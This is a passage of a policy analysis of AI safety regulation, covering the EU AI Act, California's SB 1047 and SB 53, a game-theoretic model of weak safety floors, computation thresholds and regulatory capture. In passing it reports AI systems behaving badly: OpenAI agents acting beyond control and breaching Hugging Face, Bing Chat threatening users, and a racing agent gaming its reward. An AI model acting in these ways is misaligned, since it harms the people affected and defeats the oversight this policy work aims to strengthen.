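*Misdirected work.* The frontier laws in Europe and America don't require an agency's approval before launch, so Alice's exact problem cannot arise under them. It could arise in China, where a public chatbot has to pass a content test before launch but no binding rule seems to require a test for loss of control. A Chinese safety team whose chatbot failed the content test would have a strong reason to drop other work. Nobody seems to have published how these teams spend their time, so we don't know whether this happens.

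The American laws focus on catastrophic risk and mostly require documents that leading developers already produced, so they probably take little time away from safety research. In the EU, many of the Commission's first requests were about copyright, which safety researchers don't usually work on. An article in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, cites an economist's estimate that complying with existing AI regulation costs between $4 billion and $177 billion. That range is wide, and it doesn't measure how many hours safety researchers lose.

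1a3orn's complaint about outdated rules has held up better, as the EU's ill-fitting definition of a serious incident shows.

It is too early to judge whether safety rules will favour organisations that officials already know, because nobody in Europe or America needs a permit to train a model. The exemptions so far, such as New York's for universities, help small research groups. Being well known to officials does not guarantee favourable treatment, as the export controls on two of Anthropic's models showed.

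The FRONTIER Act would provide a better test, because the Commerce Department would license the organizations that judge developers' safety measures. Officials might favor applicants that resemble accounting firms over a small group of researchers with an unfamiliar but better method.

The loss-of-influence scenario requires a law harsh enough to drive developers abroad, and no country has one. The EU is a weak test at most. Its duties apply to anyone who sells a model there, so a company that moved its laboratory would still have to give up European customers to escape them. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the AI Office's questions rather than give up those customers. A ban on training would be different, because a foreign developer that sold nothing in the country could ignore it.

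In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the opposite policy, dismantling safety oversight to win the AI race, and the belief that it makes a country more secure. Abiri thinks national security calls for stronger rules. This does not refute 1a3orn, since a country could lose influence by banning AI and still be less safe with no rules. We can learn very little about either danger from laws as light as California's.

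On entrenchment, the enacted laws can be judged by their design but not yet by their results. None of them requires a licence to train a model or bans downloadable models. The American states' revenue test puts the direct costs mainly on the companies that entrenchment would benefit. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (2025), SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act made similar efforts to spare small startups.

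The EU is more exposed to this failure because its rules have no revenue test. If hundreds of models pass its computation threshold, some small developers will have to run the same tests and file the same reports as Google. It will take years to see whether this drives them out of the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit law. They may hope to burden rivals or may simply think audits are useful, so their support is weak evidence of regulatory capture.

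The prediction about relabelled models is also worth monitoring in the EU, because the later deadline for older models gives companies a reason to describe a new model as an update of an old one.

### Rules that produce evidence

Some opponents of early regulation accept that AI may be dangerous but want proof before governments regulate it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal" rules. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had company affiliations the article did not disclose. A later note on the article acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. The article should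 have disclosed them, though its argument could still be sound.

Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is biased, because companies decide what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

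Their main argument depends on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules limit how developers work, and as they use the term, it includes duties to publish information, like the duty to print a nutrition label. They argue that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

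They also explain why companies won't record their risks voluntarily. Lawyers advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court. A legal duty would make companies write down risks anyway, and if outsiders can read what they write, companies have a reason to reduce those risks.

This is a good argument for rules like SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto. It also leaves the two sides disagreeing less than their language suggests, because Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and a registry, without specifying what regulators should do about them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) take a similar middle position. They want to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

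Casper and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the harm that process rules can do. They call the harm from requiring some unnecessary registrations "practically negligible", which is fair if registering only means spending an afternoon on a form. But if fines for breaking a safety framework lead companies to write vaguer ones, a process rule can leave the public with less information than a voluntary policy did. Casper and colleagues also don't establish how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, so a company could keep asking for another year of reports.

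Reporting duties also do not produce evidence automatically. California's attorney general had to investigate to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The state's first summary of reported incidents is due by 1 January 2027. If it is nearly empty, lawmakers should check whether the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow before concluding that the year was safe.

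## When a weak rule is worse than no rule

California's incident-reporting duty may produce almost no reports, but it probably makes nobody less safe. A weak rule is worse than no rule only if it leads companies to take less care than they otherwise would, or if it blocks something better, as a weak federal statute could by displacing stronger state laws. A rule seems unlikely to make companies less careful, since a company that already exceeds a legal minimum has no obvious reason to do less once that minimum applies. But this can happen when two companies build a product together.

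### How a legal minimum can lower safety

Many AI products are made by two companies, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions for a hospital. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The paper uses a game, a mathematical description of players who each make the choice that is best for them, given what the others will do.

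In the simplest version, the developer moves first and spends money to bring the product to safety level b0. The specialist then raises it to b1, the level that customers get. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue, with a fraction δ going to the developer. Their profits are:

- developer: δ·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- specialist: (1 − δ)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

r is the revenue from each unit of safety, while c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

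Suppose r, c0 and c1 all equal 1, and the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. The units are arbitrary. The specialist decides last and improves the product until the next small improvement would cost more than it earns, which happens 0.25 above wherever the developer left off. The developer knows this, makes the same calculation about its own spending and stops at 0.25. Customers get a product with safety 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

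Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.4 before selling the product, and requires nothing of the developer. This rule lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer can now stop working on safety. If the developer did that without the rule, the specialist would stop at 0.25, but the law makes it continue to 0.4. The developer earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned without the rule. The specialist's profit shrinks to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market.

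Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, it happens at any minimum (or "floor") between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it carries on as before. Above 0.5, the law requires more than the companies would have done anyway, so safety rises. Above 2, the product can't make a profit and neither company builds it.

The table compares several rules. The paper works out the first and last rows, and the others apply its formulas with the equal split.

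| Rule | Developer's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Floor of 0.7 for the specialist | 0.11 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.4 for the specialist and 0.1 for the developer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Floors of 0.4 for the specialist and 0.3 for the developer | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
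| Floors of 1 for the specialist and 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.7 for the specialist makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit. The developer does just enough safety work to keep the specialist from backing out of the deal. A strict duty on small companies can therefore enrich the large company that supplies them.

Adding a floor of 0.3 for the developer fixes the weak rule. The specialist adds its usual 0.25, so the product's final safety is 0.55, and it would be 0.55 even if the law required nothing of the specialist. A developer floor of only 0.1 is too low, because the developer does the minimum and final safety stays at 0.4. In the revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule can backfire when it binds the specialist alone or both companies, but not when it binds only the developer.

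With floors of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. An informal promise would not achieve this, because if the developer reached 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by continuing to 1. The developer expects the specialist to stop early, so it doesn't make the extra effort either. A law that binds both companies solves this problem, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

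### Which laws could backfire this way

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the game, some weak floor for the specialist alone will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is small, running only from 0.475 to 0.5 if the developer gets 10% of the revenue. A weak floor can also backfire when the companies negotiate the split after learning what the rule will be.

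A fuller version of the game adds performance as a second quality that the companies can pay to improve. With costs of the same general form, Laufer and colleagues find that some weak rule backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both qualities without a rule. A floor could not backfire if the companies would otherwise have spent nothing on safety, because safety could not fall any further.

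These are proofs about an imagined market with one developer and one specialist, and the paper does not test them on real companies. If several developers competed, a specialist could switch to a safer model, and fear of losing customers might stop a developer from cutting back. The companies in the imagined market can agree only on how to share revenue, but a real specialist could also demand particular safety work in its contract.

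The game also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. That is plausible for some problems, since a specialist can test a medical chatbot for bad advice and correct it. It is much less plausible for catastrophic risks, because a company that adapts a model for hospitals can do nothing about an agent that escaped from the developer's test environment months earlier.

The frontier laws in Europe and the United States put their duties on the company that trains the model, so the game gives no reason to think that they reduce safety. They also mostly require documents and procedures, while the game is about a minimum level of safety. The game is more relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. A sensible argument for them is that a model harmless in a grammar checker may be dangerous in medical screening. But if the standard for medical screening is weak and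 the developer has no duty of its own, the developer can leave safety work to the specialist.

The EU could come close to this arrangement when its rules for high-risk uses begin to apply in December 2027. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model will then have to meet safety requirements. If the underlying model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, its developer must supply documentation but has no general duty to reduce the model's risks. The high-risk requirements may well be stricter than current practice, so the game doesn't predict that this will backfire. But it gives regulators a reason to watch whether developers of smaller models start leaving more of the safety work to their customers.

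Lawmakers can avoid the problem by giving the developer a substantial duty of its own. They can also set the specialist's standard above the level that companies already reach, but for most AI products nobody has a good measure of that level. The duty on the developer is therefore the more reliable remedy.

### When the legal measure stops tracking the danger

A rule can also become harmful because it measures the wrong thing. Lawmakers often can't define exactly what they want, so they regulate something easier to measure. A 55 mph speed limit, for example, stands in for safe driving. Some people drive dangerously below the limit and others safely above it, but police can enforce a number much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

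*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when such a stand-in, or proxy, stops serving its purpose. The word "misspecification" comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by finishing the race. The agent learned to drive in circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats.

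Laws can fail in a similar way. In 1992, Congress passed a law requiring makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties to the music industry. Congress expected people to copy music with digital tape recorders, so it wrote a detailed definition that excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. The law was obsolete in less than six years. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive.

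American export controls on supercomputers are a closer parallel to AI law. The government wanted to keep hostile countries from getting machines that could help them design nuclear weapons, and it defined supercomputers by how many operations they could perform each second. In 1991, the threshold was 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the government raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, anyone could exceed any limit the government chose by linking many cheap computers together, but controls of this kind stayed in force until 2006. For several years, American companies lost sales because of the controls, which didn't keep computing power from anyone, so the country might have been better off without them.

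### Testing the computation threshold

The frontier laws use training computation as a proxy for danger, but OpenAI's GPT-5 shows a weakness in that proxy. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Ranking the two models by training computation would probably have put them in the wrong order.

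The explanation is a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text. In post-training, the developer improves it for particular purposes, such as solving problems step by step. Until recently, most developers of language models used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, though it warns that the figure is rough and varies between tests.

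Suppose a developer once needed 2×10^26 FLOP, twice California's threshold, to train a model with some dangerous ability. If the developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and left post-training unchanged, it would need only about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. The new model would be equally capable but fall below California's threshold, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 would still cover it. A lower threshold leaves room for this kind of progress, but it also covers more models that pose little danger.

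Epoch AI expected the fall in computation to be temporary, because developers would soon be unable to keep increasing post-training without much larger training runs. In September 2025, it thought GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier version of GPT was about a hundred times larger than the last, and that to continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Even if the largest models start growing again, other developers can use the same methods to build capable models below the threshold.

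Growth in computing causes the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first notable model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If trends continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of the later ones would be far behind the best models of their day. The threshold can therefore cover too many models while still missing dangerous ones. California's revenue test keeps small companies out of the heavier duties, but it doesn't help regulators identify which of a large company's models is the most dangerous.

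Outsiders also struggle to check whether a model has passed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5×10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure speculative and gives a likely range from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26, which is half to twice the threshold. Companies have better information, but even they may disagree about what to count. Epoch AI asks, for example, whether the total for a small model trained on material written by a large one should include the computation that went into the large one.

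None of this makes a threshold worse than having no rule. The companies with the most computation are still the most likely to build the most dangerous models, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably spent more on computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted. A threshold could do harm if developers chose a less safe design to stay below it. Nvidia, whose chips are used to train many AI models, redesigned two of them to fit under American export limits in 2022 and kept selling them in China. There is no public evidence that any developer has shrunk a model to stay below a threshold, and the duties are so light that doing so would rarely be worth the trouble.

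A threshold that nobody can adjust is more worrying, especially in a law that displaces others. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower its thresholds, and it might displace the state laws. If it did, no state could easily regulate a dangerous model that fell below 10^26 FLOP.

### Keeping the measure up to date

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer proxies, stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule works, and updating it quickly when it doesn't. When the wording is ambiguous, a stated purpose helps a judge choose the reading that serves it. It would do little for a numerical threshold, because 9×10^25 is below 10^26 whatever the legislature intended.

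Lawmakers can sometimes do without a proxy. The Sherman Act, America's main competition law, bans agreements in restraint of trade and leaves the details to the courts. New York's abandoned ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm took a similar approach. Such a rule doesn't become obsolete when training methods change, but companies find it harder to predict how a court will apply it.

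Reviews are useful only if someone can act on them. According to the article, American agencies often treat them as a formality. California officials can only recommend that the legislature make changes, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself or designate a model that falls below it. Designation goes furthest toward solving the problem because officials can look at what a model does without having to rely on how much computation it took.

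American agencies can change rules quickly. After Nvidia redesigned its chips, the Commerce Department announced a rule on 17 October 2023 that covered the new designs, and the rule took effect in less than a week. A federal AI law could give the department the same freedom to lower a computation threshold, but require it to explain the change and let developers challenge it.

### What policy experts feared most

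Companies have a strong interest in where lawmakers set a threshold and which companies have to comply. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets rules that serve it at the public's expense. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies seek strict rules to keep new competitors out. When OpenAI or Anthropic supports a bill, critics of AI regulation often suspect the company of doing this.

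For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that building barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

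One expert feared that companies would get lawmakers to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that use those models. Under Laufer and colleagues' assumptions, that is the arrangement in which a weak standard can lower safety. Another expert described attempts to raise the computation threshold in the EU's AI Act so that the Act would cover fewer models. Capture can therefore produce both design faults described above without any company openly opposing regulation.

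The interviewees described how companies exert influence, and the counts show how many of the 17 interviews covered each method:

- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss (15);
- advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings (13);
- influence over academic research, often through funding (10);
- control of information, such as withholding details about models (9);
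- the status of executives and technical experts (7);
- influence over the media (7).

Agenda-setting can be hard to tell from useful advice. One interviewee thought voluntary policies like Anthropic's essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another suggested large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they would have little to change while their competitors had to catch up. California's SB 53 fits that description fairly well, but it also made companies punishable for breaking their promises, so it may serve the public as well as the companies.

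These interviews are evidence of what informed people feared in early 2024, before any American frontier law had passed. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and the number who mentioned a method doesn't measure how well it works. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The definition also makes capture hard to prove. New York removed its ban on dangerous releases, which is the kind of weakening the experts feared, but this would count as capture only if industry influence caused it and the public was worse off as a result.

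A captured rule would not always be worse than no rule. If a company persuades lawmakers to adopt a weak reporting duty, the public still gets a few more reports. The harm comes when the company also persuades them to cancel a stronger rule, or to move a duty to someone less able to carry it out.

### Making capture harder

Wei and colleagues' main remedy is for governments and independent groups to build their own expertise, so they don't have to rely on companies to explain the technology. The British AI Security Institute shows that a government can build this expertise without legal powers. Independent funding and access to computing power would give similar independence to university researchers, many of whom now depend on the companies they study.

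Disclosure of lobbying meetings would help a little, but most of the experts doubted that transparency alone could control industry influence. One recommended consulting outside groups before a bill is drafted, because the first draft determines much of what follows. In the FRONTIER Act, for example, a few words determine which state laws stay in force. Wider consultation slows lawmaking, however, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this is a real drawback when the technology is changing so fast.

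Stricter limits on moving between government and industry could also help, though governments need to recruit people who understand AI, many of whom work for AI companies. The same problem arises with private auditors. California could easily improve AB 1405 by restoring the waiting period before an auditor may take a job with a client.

The EU's technical standards will need particular protection. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law, so a weak standard could shield a company that the Commission might otherwise have fined. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that industry had more resources than others to help write standards. The EU could pay independent safety researchers to take part, and the Commission could refuse to recognise a standard that requires less than the code does now.

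## Whether to press for small steps or a comprehensive law

People who want stronger AI laws can spend their limited time on a modest bill that will probably pass, or on a demanding one that would reduce risk much more but will probably fail. California's legislature passed a demanding bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A modest one became law a year later.

A "comprehensive" law can be broad, covering many uses of AI from hiring to medicine, or strict, imposing heavy duties, perhaps on only five or six companies. People debating small steps often confuse the two, although broad and strict laws attract different opponents and fail for different reasons.

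### Who favours which, and why

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and extinction risk, welcomes weak rules but would rather work for strong ones. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can prove it safe. In 2026 he described four ways weak rules might help. They can lower the risk slightly by themselves, bring frightening incidents to light, and give governments what a later ban would need, such as knowledge of who is training large models. They may also make stricter laws seem less extreme to politicians, though he found the evidence for this inconclusive.

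Dickens's main objection is that time spent on a weak bill could have gone into a strong one, and there may not be many years left. That is a reason not to campaign for weak bills, but it is not a reason to oppose them. An organisation that publicly supported SB 53 gave up almost nothing, because no stronger bill was competing with it. Dickens holds his view tentatively, and says that what someone in policy works on probably depends more on their situation than on which approach is better in the abstract.

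He expects little from incident reporting because it relies on luck. Incidents might not happen, might go unnoticed, or might come too late. The events of 2026 showed that incidents do happen. They also supported his worry that incidents might go unnoticed, since OpenAI learned from Hugging Face what its own agents had done.

A contributor to *Best practices already exist*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, calls debating how strict measures should ultimately be "a bit of a luxury problem". The contributor argues that basic measures should come first because without them nobody gets the feedback that would show whether stronger ones are necessary.

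Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has called anything short of a full ban a "sad little consolation prize", The Decoder reports. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that superintelligence differs from most campaign issues, where results grow roughly in line with effort. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. But he thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks a national ban would also fail, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere. He wants a treaty that would confine the chips used for large AI models to a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with military force as the last resort against a country that defies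 it.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that one all-or-nothing danger outweighs everything else. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a better filter at one company reduces the danger even if its rivals do nothing. Even if only a treaty can save us, it still matters whether weak national laws make one more likely. Yudkowsky himself may have strengthened one partial measure, a national ban on new data centres. When politicians consulted him about it, he replied that an AI abroad could kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks his reply may have had some effect.

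In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) answers that Congress won't pass anything so ambitious unless its members fear losing their seats. Even popular measures stall without that pressure. Most Americans have supported legal cannabis since 2013, but it is still illegal under federal law. On this view, advocates should put their effort into elections, whichever bill they prefer.

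### The doubts about regulating development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, agrees with Yudkowsky that no single country can control what AI the world builds, but he concludes that governments should mostly stop trying. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, separates the use of AI, which he thinks governments can regulate within their borders, from the development of ever more capable models. He sees three obstacles to regulating development:

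- Verification. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.
- Self-interest. Countries tend to abandon agreements that become expensive, as many did with their climate targets, and AI also brings military power.
- Benefits. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses a means of mass destruction. A country that gives up AI development also loses better cancer diagnosis and faster drug discovery, and its voters will notice.

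Koonin exaggerates the first obstacle when he writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". Even with ten thousand fast chips, a developer would need months to train a model at California's threshold, which would cost far more than a credit card could cover. His point holds better for models a few years behind the best, which become cheaper to train as methods improve. An inspection regime could also supervise every large cluster of chips, whatever its owner says it is for. Yudkowsky proposes roughly this kind of regime, which would be far more intrusive than any AI law so far.

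The second obstacle is harder to dismiss while President Trump opposes any global regulation of AI. But even some sceptics of ordinary arms control support international agreements on AI. In another paper for the Hoover Institution, where Koonin works, the historian Niall Ferguson argues that AI's dangers justify a rapid détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control. Koonin would limit international agreements to narrow subjects, such as AI systems that design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems.

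In domestic policy, Koonin opposes requiring approval before release and prefers transparency. But he would have frontier laboratories keep detailed records of tests and incidents and open them to a government body, though he warns that such rules can decay into "compliance theater". He also sees merit in letting supervisors require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. SB 53 gives no California official that power, so even a prominent doubter would go further than the state did.

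Other supporters of transparency see it as preparation for later rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins present SB 53 as a blueprint for measures that generate evidence. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published safety policies could also help a court decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risk wouldn't make the average American trust AI companies more, but that the bill could still be worth doing.

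### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the year before his SB 53. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the computation cost more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the FLOP threshold every year. The bill had no revenue test, so a rich laboratory with no sales would have had the same duties as Google.

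Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell readily whether the company had followed it. Many of today's frameworks are too vague to meet that requirement. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

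The bill's strongest provision was an outcome duty that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. They also could not use such a model internally, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

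A court judging whether a company had taken reasonable care could have compared its safety protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. SB 53 probably allows a company to sell a model with a weak filter against weapons requests. Under a reasonable-care standard, that company could have lost in court because its rivals' filters were better.

SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits from January 2026, an annual compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and checks by cloud companies on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance.

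If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training computation cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or for an order to change the company's conduct.

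A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. The listed incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI's models were above the thresholds, it would have been much harder than under SB 53 for the company to argue that it didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach.

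### The veto

The legislature had already changed the bill considerably. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows that lawmakers removed a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' reports, and replaced certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement. But they also moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026 and extended the ban on dangerous models, which already covered public and commercial use, to most internal use.

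The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California law might be justified if Congress failed to act. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the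 most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether a company used it for sensitive purposes.

These reasons don't explain why he signed SB 53 a year later. That law kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, put most of its duties on an even smaller group of companies, and still applied regardless of what a model is used for. It differs mainly in what companies must do. Transformer says Newsom gave in to industry pressure, which is plausible but hard to prove. He may also have thought a threshold based on size was tolerable for a disclosure law but too crude for a ban.

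Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate press release.

### What it took to pass SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener amended SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. According to Transformer, the group mostly endorsed the kinds of policy Newsom had vetoed, but it avoided any serious discussion of legal liability. SB 53 also left liability out, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener announced the new version with the words "No liability".

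The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists further cuts that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. The committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, describes what had happened to the shutdown requirement by then. The table compares the main provisions across versions.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
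|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Shutting down a model | The developer must be able to | The developer must disclose whether it can | No specific requirement |
| Annual revenue that brings the heavier duties | No revenue test | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the law's coverage | A state agency | The attorney general | Only the legislature |
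| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The most damaging cut lawmakers made may have been to limit several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Few people noticed the change, but it is largely why the law probably didn't cover the Hugging Face breach.

Despite the concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it again, though the committee cautions that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Transformer reports that opponents of SB 1047 had warned about liability, while opponents of SB 53 complained about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin, by then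 at the advocacy group Encode, said that some of the critics were "just never going to be happy".

SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had passed SB 1047 by the same margin, so most senators had been willing to vote for the stronger bill. The cuts only had to win over the governor, and nobody knows whether he would have signed a version with audits or a $10 million fine.

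### Is there a ratchet?

Supporters of small steps hope that each law will lead to a stricter one and be hard to reverse. The recent record looks promising. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added audits in July 2026, and the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced later that month, would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. In November, other members of Congress proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency before release.

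But the trend partly restores what was lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That bill already had audits, a release ban and a shutdown requirement in 2024, before any American state had a disclosure law for frontier models. If he had signed it, California's first audits would have begun in 2026, while Illinois's begin in 2028. And the emergency powers exist only in bills, which are much easier for a politician to propose than to pass.

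The order of events within each jurisdiction doesn't fit a ratchet either. If it did, California would be furthest along, because it had the first disclosure law, but its 2026 laws on verifiers and auditors don't require any developer to hire one. Illinois adopted disclosure and audits together. Congress has passed neither, yet it has the most drastic proposals.

One state's law can lead another state to strengthen or weaken its own. Illinois built on California's SB 53, but New York weakened its RAISE Act to match it. Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected SB 53 to help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. Instead, SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a respectable alternative to the release ban, and California's standard became an upper limit for New York rather than a minimum. Without SB 53, though, she might have vetoed the whole act,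 as Governor Newsom did with California's earlier bill.

The incidents of 2026 explain part of the trend better than a ratchet does, but they don't explain how it began. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the first federal draft with licensed verifiers had appeared in June. The FRONTIER Act came less than two weeks after the break-in, so its sponsors may already have had its new emergency power in mind. More capable models may have prompted these earlier steps. The incidents explain the November proposals much better, especially the rewritten FRONTIER Act's plan to expand incident reporting.

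Incidents create political will, but they don't produce laws on their own. British ministers read the same news, yet their September update listed no frontier AI bill. An existing law gives politicians something specific to amend, and California had one when its governor ordered that the definition of an incident be reconsidered.

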